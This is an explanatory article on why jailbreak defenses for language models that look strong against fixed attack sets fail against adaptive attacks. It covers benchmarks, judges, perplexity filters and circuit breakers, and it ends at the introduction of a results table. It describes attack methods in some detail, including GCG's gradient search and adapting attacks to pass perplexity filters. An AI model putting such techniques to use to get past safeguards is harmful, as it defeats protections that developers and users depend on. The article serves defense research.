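# Jailbreak defenses that passed fixed attack sets and failed against adaptive attacks

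## Jailbreaks, defenses and the measurement of attack success

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse requests for things like malware or advice on committing a crime, but since ChatGPT's release people have shared prompts that get an answer anyway. A paper on a new defense normally reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden answer, and that rate is often close to zero. It often rises steeply once someone designs an attack against that particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero rates. Both the low and the high rates can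 be accurate, because they come from different tests.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic response to an original prompt P that asks for something safety training rules out. They sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, such as a model explaining bath bombs when asked about bombs. They did not grade the answers for accuracy because they only wanted to know whether the attack had overcome the model's refusal.

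Prompt injection is a different attack that often appears in the same papers. A third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking, where a user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injection, where a third party works against the intent of the user. An injection may leak the user's private data or delete their files. The two attacks have separate benchmarks, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how a defense will do on the other.

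### Why refusal training leaves room

A language model first learns to predict text from a large, varied collection of writing. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training process.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. The first is competing objectives, where the pressure to follow instructions and continue a text plausibly can outweigh the pressure to refuse. An attacker can exploit this by, for instance, asking for an answer that opens with words no refusal would follow. When the researchers replaced those words with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. The second is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore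 understand and answer a request in an unusual encoding that its refusal examples never included.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strong models of early 2023. They succeeded on all 32 prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break their models), even though safety training had targeted such requests. Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would help, since the conflict lies in the training objective. They also argued that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise an attacker can exploit abilities that the model has and the safeguard lacks.

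It is still unclear how much this account explains. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons why safeguards fail remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to study mismatched generalization. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. If so, a test set that contains every known technique individually could show a zero attack success rate for a model that fails against two of them combined.

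### Where a defense can sit

Developers can add protection in four places:

- In the prompt, a guard adds or rearranges instructions, for example a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, and leaves the model's weights alone.
- At the input or output, a filter screens what goes into the model or what comes out of it, often by means of a separate classifier.
- In the weights, further training on harmful requests or on attack prompts makes refusal more likely.
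- In the internal representations, the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer, a defense detects or disrupts the patterns that accompany harmful content.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) divide defenses more coarsely into system-level defenses, which wrap the model in external safeguards, and model-level defenses, which alter the model itself. They count system prompts as model-level. They write that filtering is the defense companies use most in production. A known weakness of output filters is that a jailbroken model can encode its answer so that the filter does not recognize it. They therefore recommend combining filters with defenses inside the model.

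### How a test runs

A researcher with a new defense usually takes harmful requests from a public set, applies one or more attacks to each request, sends the results to the defended model and has a judge score the answers. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues write the result as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the harmful behavior, x₁ to x_N are the N test prompts that the attack method produced for it, f is the model with any defense in place, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

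A defense that blocks everything gets a perfect ASR of zero by this formula, so a useful report also gives false positives, the harmless requests that the defense blocks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) supplies 100 harmless requests, each matched in topic to a harmful one. For instance, a request for the business model of a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that illegally used charitable donations. Without any added defense, the open model Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, which makes Llama-2's good record against attacks look less impressive. Chao and colleagues present the check as a quick way to spot over-cautious systems and say that it does not replace proper tests of usefulness. Some of the harmless requests are also borderline.

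The attack success rate also depends on how successes are counted. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-4 with several prompts. The best single prompt succeeded on 34.5% of behaviors, but the rate was 46.9% when they counted a behavior as broken if any of the prompts worked. The second number better describes an attacker who can try again.

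### AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench for their 2023 paper. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to output exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviors by hand, then had a model without safety training generate more from five examples at a time. This produced many near-duplicates, and only 58 unique behaviors remained after Mazeika and colleagues removed reworded requests. They also sampled 20 behaviors and found the information for half of them with Google, so a successful attack may give the attacker little that a web search would not.

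Researchers used AdvBench to test Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), now the best-known attack optimizer, a program that searches for a successful attack by repeated trial and scoring. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. It scores each string by the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree tends to continue. In each round, GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the score, to shortlist replacements at every position in the string. It then tries a random batch from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and repeats the process. The resulting strings usually read as gibberish. GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 behaviors against Vicuna-7B.

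HarmBench is larger, with 510 behaviors that Mazeika and colleagues wrote by hand. They condensed the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary and wrote behaviors that would break laws or widely held norms, leaving out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Of the 510, 200 resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 with an image. The context makes the requests specific, and a web search for 20 of the contextual behaviors turned up none. To discourage tuning to the test, they set aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for final evaluation, and they supply a second judge for attackers to optimize against. None of the 18 attack methods they ran on 33 models and defenses worked well against every model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack.

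Chao and colleagues kept JailbreakBench deliberately small, with 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are new, 27 come from HarmBench and an earlier competition, and 18 come from AdvBench. The benchmark also includes matched harmless requests, a public archive of working attack prompts, ready-made implementations of five defenses, and a leaderboard. The AdvBench behaviors were often easier to elicit than the new ones. For example, PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench behaviors and 58% of the new ones, though the comparison is rough because only 18 behaviors came from AdvBench.

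### The judge

Early work scored answers by looking for stock phrases. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), as in the GCG work before it, an attack succeeds if the answer contains none of about thirty strings, mostly apologies and disclaimers. This method counts a rambling answer with no harmful content as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a refusal if the answer mentions that the act is "illegal", because that word is on the list.

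Chao and colleagues measured how bad this is. Three experts labeled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. Six judges then scored all 300:

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless answers counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
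| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed three in five successful attacks, so any defense would look better if Llama Guard were the judge. HarmBench's judge had agreed with human labels 93% of the time in Mazeika and colleagues' tests on their own data. That judge's lower score here comes largely from the 100 harmless examples.

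Judges also apply different standards. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote has errors, to separate willingness from competence. The JailbreakBench judge requires specific harmful details. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on generated tokens can change the ASR by up to 30% when answers are scored with phrase lists. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens, and JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

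All this makes rates from different papers hard to compare. For GCG against Llama-2-7B with no added defense, Zou and colleagues reported 56%, Mazeika and colleagues 31.8% and Chao and colleagues 3%. Chao and colleagues attributed their low figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. A near-zero ASR for a defended model therefore means little without the ASR for the same attack, requests and judge with the defense switched off.

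Better judges can improve the measurement of attack success only to a limited extent. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a judge able to detect every jailbreak would solve the jailbreak problem, presumably because a developer could use it to filter the model's outputs.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

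A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted moves and resources. JailbreakBench, for example, lets the attacker write a prompt of any length but not change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer.

The attacker's access to the model is the part of the threat model that varies most. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who get numerical scores for possible outputs from those who get only the finished text.

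Keeping a model's weights secret gives less protection than one might expect. Zou and colleagues optimized adversarial strings on open models and then tried them, unchanged, on commercial ones. Counting an attack as successful if any of several strings worked, they reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT rates were high partly because one of the open models was Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

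The attack budget is the amount of queries, computing time or human effort an attacker can use. At its default settings, GCG takes 256,000 queries per behavior. Another attack in JailbreakBench combines a hand-made template with random search and needed an average of 25 queries against Llama-2, but Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to prepare the template and its starting string. Boreiko and colleagues prefer to count total arithmetic operations, which do not depend on the attacker's hardware.

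Researchers disagree about whether a defense should get credit for making attacks require more computation. Boreiko and colleagues treat that computation as one of several layers of protection, though they worry that some defenses look robust only because testing them takes so much of it. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large amounts of computation and ask only whether they can beat the defense. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer security like that of encryption, which would take more computation to break than anyone has. That standard is sensible for claims of robustness, but a company that wants to deter casual abusers may reasonably care how much computation an attack takes.

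Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on military ciphers in 1883, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how the system works and lacks only the key. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker knows how a language model's defense works, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's ignorance. Real attackers often know less, but they can probe a public chatbot for as long as they like, and a defense that relies on their ignorance may fail if someone leaks or guesses its design.

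### Replay, generic optimizer, adaptive attack

Take an invented case. A company puts a filter in front of its chatbot, a small classifier that it trained on thousands of known role-play jailbreaks. A tester has 100 harmful requests and could go about the test in any of these ways:

- Replay. The tester copies old role-play prompts from a public list and inserts the requests. The filter blocks 98 of them, the chatbot refuses one more, and the ASR is 1%.
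- Generic optimizer. The tester runs a published attack program without changing it. It searches for prompts that make the chatbot agree, but nothing in its score depends on the filter. It finds plenty that would have worked on the bare chatbot. The filter stops most of them, and the ASR is 12%.
- Adaptive attack. The tester asks what the filter assumes, notices that it learned only from role-play, and drops role-play. The tester also changes the optimizer's score so that a candidate counts only if it passes the filter and the chatbot complies. The ASR is 85%.

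Replaying known prompts and running a generic optimizer against the same filter both use a fixed attack set, a list of prompts or unchanged methods that the tester picked without regard to the defense. Nasr and colleagues criticize both practices in current research, and note that researchers have broken one image-classifier defense after another with variants of known attacks. Wei and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if it picks the next prompt based on the model's earlier answers, as PAIR does. In a stricter sense, an attack is adaptive only if someone designed or tuned it against the particular defense it faces.

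Chao and colleagues write in JailbreakBench that a proper evaluation of the defenses they tested should use adaptive attacks, and that replaying prompts made for an undefended model gives only a lower bound on worst-case attack success. They did not standardize attack implementations because they expected attacks to differ between defenses. But they acknowledge that their own results for defenses come from replay. Boreiko and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for ignoring adaptive attacks. This criticism is fair to the published results but not to JailbreakBench's design.

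Replaying fixed prompts can miss a defense's weaknesses. One of the five defenses replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time. Against Vicuna it cut the success rate of the random-search prompts from 89% to 2%, and no replayed attack succeeded more than 24% of the time on any of the four models. Chao and colleagues found this "surprisingly effective". But the attack had tuned those prompts word by word for a model that received them intact, so a few swapped words could be expected to spoil them. The replay doesn't test whether the defense would hold against someone searching for prompts that survive the swaps. SmoothLLM, which tries several randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 4%, but cut that of a popular hand-written template only from 90% to 73%.

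Mazeika and colleagues also call adaptive attacks vital but explain why their large comparison has none. An attack adapted to a filter or another external safeguard is specific to that safeguard, so a benchmark cannot include one attack that suits them all, and it becomes hard to tell a robust defense from one that nobody has tested properly. They therefore compared model-level defenses, whose robustness they thought an existing set of attacks could show more easily. HarmBench leaves the attacker's access for each user to set, although *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) credits it with a clearly specified threat model.

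Confidence in model-level defenses looks too high. Mazeika and colleagues trained their model, R2D2, on GCG prompts that they kept updating during training. GCG then succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time. The gain was smaller against PAIR and other attacks that do not resemble GCG, so testing with a set of attacks made up mostly of GCG variants would have made the training look more effective than it was.

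## Perplexity filters and their re-tests

GCG's strings usually read as gibberish, so a developer might hope to catch them without working out what they do. A perplexity filter tries this with little compute. It measures each incoming prompt's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is to a language model, and blocks the prompt if the number is above a threshold. In the weeks after the GCG paper came out in July 2023, Alon and Kamfonas tested the idea on jailbreaks in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), as did Neel Jain and colleagues in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023). Both groups found that the filter stopped nearly all GCG prompts. Jain and colleagues also tried to get past the filter and mostly failed, but Boreiko and colleagues mostly succeeded in 2025 using better methods.

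### How the filter scores a prompt

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity condenses the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next into a single number. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas write it as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens. If every token has probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

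The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the whole prompt, which dilutes the effect of a few unlikely tokens. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, eight with probability 0.1 (10⁻¹) and two adjacent ones with probability 0.0001 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the sign, the average exponent is (8 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.6, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is 10^1.6, or about 40. The two rare tokens on their own have a perplexity of 10,000. Longer prompts dilute the effect more. If the same two tokens are in a 100-token prompt and the other 98 have probability 0.1, the whole-prompt perplexity is about 11, compared with 10 without them.

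A windowed filter deals with this by computing perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and blocking the prompt if any stretch is above the threshold. A window of two tokens would score 10,000 in both examples. A window of four that contains the two rare tokens would score about 316, so window length matters.

The layout of the windows also matters. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into adjacent blocks, so the effect of an unusual stretch of text that straddles two blocks is split between them. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) move the window one token at a time and take the highest perplexity. They note that JailbreakBench's comparison averaged perplexity over the entire prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* tries to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack.

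Short texts cause the opposite problem, because a single unlikely token dominates the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that under GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI, "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, while "This film is goodd", with one extra letter, has a perplexity of about 1,045. A filter might block the misspelled sentence and pass the original, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

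### Tests against unmodified attacks

Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code against Vicuna-7B for 50 hours and collected 1,407 prompts. Using GPT-2 to compute perplexity, they found that nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200. For comparison, they used about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including questions, instructions and requests for code.

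Many of the ordinary prompts scored low, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores often came from single words, short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English. The best single threshold was about 1,000, which the misspelled film review would have exceeded. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a plain threshold would block too many harmless prompts.

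A small classifier used perplexity and length in tokens to separate GCG attacks from harmless prompts with very high perplexity. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a complete request followed by an adversarial string, whereas many of those harmless prompts were only a few words long. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which are ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity.

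Alon and Kamfonas did not attack their own filter. They ran GCG as a black box at its default settings, and noted that the perplexity of its strings would probably drop if an attacker reconfigured it. They also wrote that their proposal would not be relevant to an attack that had already achieved the perplexity of human text. Their evaluation was a replay test, so the 99% detection rate applies only to GCG as published.

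Jain and colleagues tested how well standard ideas from research on image classifiers carry over to language models, and perplexity filtering was one of several that they tried. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so all the plain harmful requests passed the filter. This is sensible because a model trained to refuse should refuse those without help, and the filter only has to catch what an attack adds. For the windowed version, they used blocks of ten tokens and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any block in AdvBench.

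In tests on five open models without a filter, GCG strings succeeded on 96% of requests against Guanaco, 79% against Vicuna, 70% against Falcon, 12% against MPT and 4% against ChatGLM. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models. The windowed filter blocked every attack prompt on all five.

The filters had high false-positive rates. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter blocked about 6% of prompts on average and the windowed filter about 9%. Each model computed its own perplexities, and the results varied widely. The windowed filter blocked 16% of the prompts with Guanaco and 2.5% with ChatGLM. Jain and colleagues called blocking one in ten harmless requests untenable.

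Mura and colleagues later got similar detection with far fewer false positives. They protected 13 models, using a single separate model to compute the perplexity of each prompt over a sliding ten-token window. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts would exceed it. GCG's success rate fell to zero on every model, including Vicuna-13B, where it had been 89.9%.

The success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves long templates of fluent text, also fell to zero everywhere, from as high as 94.3%. Its templates lower the prompt's average perplexity, but some short stretches are still improbable enough to trip a sliding window. The 0.5% false positive rate is a rough figure because it represents only three of 600 prompts, and Mura and colleagues measured it on the same prompts they had used to set the threshold. A service with many users who write code or mix languages would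 probably block a larger share of harmless prompts.

### The attack that Jain and colleagues designed

In 2023, Jain and colleagues did what Alon and Kamfonas had not done and gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They added low perplexity to GCG's usual goal, so that the optimizer minimized

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where L_target is low when the model is likely to agree, L_ppl is low when the string has low perplexity, and α sets the balance between them.

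The optimizer could not keep perplexity low and the attack effective at the same time. As α rose, the success rate fell, and it soon dropped below the rate for the same harmful requests with no attack. At the highest α where the attack still helped, almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

Shorter strings worked somewhat better. Of three lengths, the middle one jailbroke the model 52% of the time on average and passed the ten-token window filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for the longest. A string that passes the filter may still fail to jailbreak the model, so at most 32% of the middle-length attempts can have done both.

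Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up even against a white-box attacker, at least with the optimizers then available. They expected that an optimizer could fool an image classifier and evade a detector at the same time with little trouble, because it can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts. They thought text was harder to optimize because a string has few tokens, and each can only be swapped for another whole token.

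"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" leaves open whether text optimizers will improve quickly, and it names better optimizers as the most important open question for the field. It also limits the attack to the number of model evaluations in the original GCG work, 513,000 over two models. How much computation an attacker should be allowed is disputed.

### The re-test by Boreiko and colleagues

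Boreiko and colleagues wanted a common way to compare jailbreak attacks. They reasoned that because perplexity filters are an established defense, attacks must in practice have low perplexity. But perplexities from different language models are not comparable, as the spread in the AlpacaEval results suggests, and it is hard to explain why a large model assigns a particular string a low probability.

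They therefore replaced the language model with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the one token before it. In its simplest form,

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

with counts taken from one trillion tokens of text. The result does not depend on which chatbot is under attack, and anyone can look up the pair of tokens that caused a prompt to fail. Boreiko and colleagues computed perplexity over a rolling window of eight tokens and set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

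They then adapted well-known attacks to the filter, so that each attack searched for strings that would both pass it and jailbreak the model. The strongest was PRS, the template with random search that also appears in JailbreakBench. It changes a string at the end of the prompt at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but no gradients. Its average success rate over ten models was as follows:

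| Test | Average ASR of PRS |
|---|---|
| No filter | 0.89 |
| Filter, attack not adapted to it | 0.00 |
| Filter, attack adapted to it | 0.82 |

The first two rows alone would make the filter look like a perfect defense. In the third row, which uses the same filter, models and basic attack, the filter lowers the attack's success rate by only seven percentage points.

The average hides differences between models. On Llama-2-7B, which is unusually quick to refuse, the adapted attack's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.62, and the attack took more computation. A filter seems to help more when the model it protects is hard to jailbreak, though one model is weak evidence for this. Perhaps fewer strings work on such a model, and the filter removes some of them.

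One reasonable objection to treating this as a refutation of the 2023 result is that a bigram model is a crude measure of fluency. It considers only neighboring pairs, so it could pass a nonsense string made of plausible pairs that a filter using a large language model would flag. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by adapting PRS to filters that use a language model, both over the whole prompt and in windows. The success rate fell by about as much as it did with the bigram filter, so the bigram model's crudeness does not explain the result, at least for that one target.

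The other objection, that their threshold was lenient, is correct. It passed 99.9% of natural text, whereas the filters that Jain and colleagues tested blocked between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter filter leaves an attacker less room. But few companies could accept blocking that many ordinary requests, and Jain and colleagues did not think they should. The lenient threshold also stopped PRS completely when nobody had adapted the attack to the filter. Even at that threshold, the filter blocked some prompts in languages other than English, so a lower one would block more harmless prompts.

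### Weak adaptive tests

Boreiko and colleagues write that the earlier results gave a false sense of security because the attacks were either not adapted to the filters or adapted badly. Alon and Kamfonas's paper plainly contains no adaptive attack. The problem is harder to spot in Jain and colleagues' paper, which does include one, with a white-box attacker, a modified objective and a search over string lengths. That attack was too weak to find prompts that could get past the filter, and a reviewer who asked only whether the researchers had tried an adaptive attack would have missed this.

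Some signs of this were visible in 2023. Most clearly, the attack did worse than no attack. Jain and colleagues had set their threshold so that every plain AdvBench request passes, so a competent attacker should never do worse than sending the plain request. When an optimizer does, its search has gone wrong, and its failure is poor evidence about the defense. Their paper describes the same problem with image classifiers, where some defenses appeared to work because they stalled the optimizer, until researchers changed the optimization procedure and broke them.

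Using a weighted sum as the objective may have weakened the attack further. A string passes the filter once its perplexity is below a threshold, but a weighted sum keeps rewarding lower perplexity after that point, and the optimizer may reduce the string's effect on the model to achieve it. An attacker can avoid this tradeoff by treating the filter as a pass-or-fail condition.

By then, people had also jailbroken models with low-perplexity prompts written by hand. Alon and Kamfonas had 79 examples designed for GPT-4, with perplexities like those of regular text. So the 2023 experiment showed only that GCG, with one added term and a fixed amount of computation, had trouble finding a low-perplexity jailbreak, not that a successful jailbreak must have high perplexity.

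Later optimizers have evaded perplexity filters more easily. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used an attack called BEAST, which builds its string token by token from continuations that are likely under a language model. On a random sample of inputs, the strings got past a perplexity filter that the researchers had implemented. Most of their tests used classification tasks such as spotting spam, so the finding does not transfer directly to jailbreaks.

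But their main result is relevant to any adaptive test. The success rate rose smoothly as they gave the attack more computation, both for undefended models and for models trained to resist it. If jailbreaks behave the same way, testing one attack with one amount of computation measures a single point on a curve, and a low success rate there does not show how high the rate would be with more computation.

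Jain and colleagues limited their result to the text optimizers of September 2023, and that qualification turned out to be important. It was defensible to claim that perplexity filters resisted those optimizers, but not that they resist adaptive attacks in general. Because the paper's own adaptive test came out in the defense's favor, it is easy to cite it for the broader claim.

### What the filter still does

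Perplexity filters still work well for their original purpose in the 2023 papers, which was to stop unreadable strings that weren't designed to evade them. Anyone can copy such strings from a public archive or generate them with published code, and the results of Mura and colleagues suggest that a sliding-window filter can block nearly all of them while rejecting few harmless prompts. Adapted attacks also take somewhat more work against a perplexity filter and, on some models, succeed noticeably less often.

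Perplexity filtering is less useful against readable attacks. The filter that Mura and colleagues built cut the success rate of PAIR's rewritten prompts against Vicuna-13B from 66% to 18.9%. They attribute the drop to the long-winded prompts such attacks produce, which tend to contain a few improbable stretches. Nobody had adapted PAIR to the filter, so the true protection is probably smaller. Short requests in ordinary wording got through much more easily.

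*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a starker result for fluent jailbreaks. Across 3,000 records and five thresholds, a perplexity detector flagged no prompts, although 346 of them had jailbroken the model. The researchers call this a "deployment failure rather than a design failure" because the detector works on the kind of attack it was built for. That description is generous, since the detector works on unmodified attacks of that kind but misses PRS, which also relies on an optimized string, once someone adapts it.

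Jain and colleagues suggested a more modest use that remains fairly useful despite the re-test results. A company can send a high-perplexity prompt to other defenses instead of refusing it, or use the flag to help find accounts that are trying to break the model. A false positive then leads to some extra computation instead of a refused customer. A skilled attacker would still avoid the flag, so the company would mostly catch people who reuse other people's strings. Google DeepMind has also tested perplexity filtering on its Gemini models as a defense against prompt injection.

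## Circuit breakers and their re-tests

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) presented a defense that trains a model so that its own computation breaks down when it starts to produce a harmful answer. The defense is meant to work however the prompt is worded, unlike a perplexity filter, which an attacker can get past by finding better wording. Three of the researchers had helped to create GCG a year earlier. Over ten tests, their main method cut the average attack success rate on Meta's Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of ability. The next month, other researchers repeated one of the ten tests with a better-designed attack and reached a 100% success rate.

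### The argument for acting on representations

A model's internal representations are lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. They encode what the model has computed about the text so far, apparently including whether it is harmful.

Refusal training and adversarial training, which adds attack prompts to the training data, both teach a model which answer to give. Zou and colleagues argue that both methods leave the harmful computation intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the harmful answer. They wanted to damage that computation instead.

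"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that the method should work against any attack. A successful jailbreak makes the model produce harmful text, and the paper reasons that the model can only do this by passing through internal states that represent harmful content. Those states would depend on the content and not on the prompt that led to it, so training that disrupts them should stop role-play, gibberish strings and tricks that nobody has invented yet. The paper calls the approach attack-agnostic because it considers the representation behind a harmful output "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A developer would only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, instead of anticipating every possible prompt.

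The argument for circuit breakers relies mostly on the claim that harmful internal states don't depend on the attack. The paper supports this indirectly, by showing that a range of attacks mostly failed. If a model can produce the same harmful text from quite different internal states, an attacker may be able to find one that the training didn't change.

### Representation rerouting step by step

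"Circuit breakers" is a name for a family of techniques. The one that Zou and colleagues developed and tested most is representation rerouting, which needs two collections of text:

- The circuit breaker set holds harmful material. The researchers had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely matched a HarmBench behavior, since they planned to use HarmBench for the test.
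- The retain set holds text on which the model should go on working as before. It includes ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

Circuit breaker training needs extra preparation when the model already refuses well. Llama-3 would refuse most of the requests in the circuit breaker set, so its harmful states would rarely appear during training. Its version of the set therefore omits the requests and keeps only the harmful answers, so that the model reads harmful text with nothing to refuse. Llama-3's retain set also includes added examples of refusals, so that the training does not weaken its existing caution.

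Training then compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy whose weights can change. Both copies read the same harmful text, and the rerouting loss measures how similar their representations are:

L_s = max(0, cos(r_orig, r_new)), where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here r_orig is the original model's representation and r_new is the representation in the model being trained. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and the original model's representation of some harmful text was (3, 4). If the new model's is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If training moves it to (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0.

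The cutoff at zero stops the training from pushing the new representation past a right angle with the original. Without it, the training would keep pushing toward the opposite point, (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1. Zou and colleagues only wanted the new representation to be useless for producing the harmful text, and a right angle is enough for that.

The retain loss does the opposite job on the retain set. It is the ordinary distance between the two representations,

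L_r = ‖r_orig − r_new‖

and it is zero only if the new model represents harmless text exactly as the original did.

The training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change as it proceeds. At step t of T steps,

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

where α is a constant. For Llama-3, α was 10. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The training first concentrates on breaking the harmful representations and then gives more and more weight to repairing any damage to the harmless ones.

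The researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights and applied the rerouting loss at two of the model's layers. Training took only 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The cosine loss was more stable than the other rerouting losses they tried. Training did not converge when the loss pushed harmful representations toward one fixed random direction, and picking a new random direction at every step worked only for some choices of direction.

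A model with circuit breakers may start on a harmful answer and then trail off into nonsense or stop. To see when the mechanism acts, the researchers gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its representations with and without circuit breakers. The two diverged from the tenth layer onward while the model was still reading that opening. In another example, the circuit breakers took effect only after the model had begun to write.

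### The reported results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and on Mistral-7B, which has much weaker refusal training. They used HarmBench's behaviors and judge, and checked the judge's decisions by hand. One of the ten tests sent the plain harmful request, and the other nine used attacks. These included GCG, PAIR and several attacks that need unusual access to the model. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In an embedding attack, the attacker optimizes the numbers that the model would normally compute from each token, instead of the text itself. Another attack altered the model's internal states directly.

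The table shows some of the tests and also includes R2D2, the Mistral-based model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG prompts, and Cygnet, a stronger version of Llama-3. Attack success rates are in percent. MT-Bench is a general test of how well a model follows instructions, and higher scores are better.

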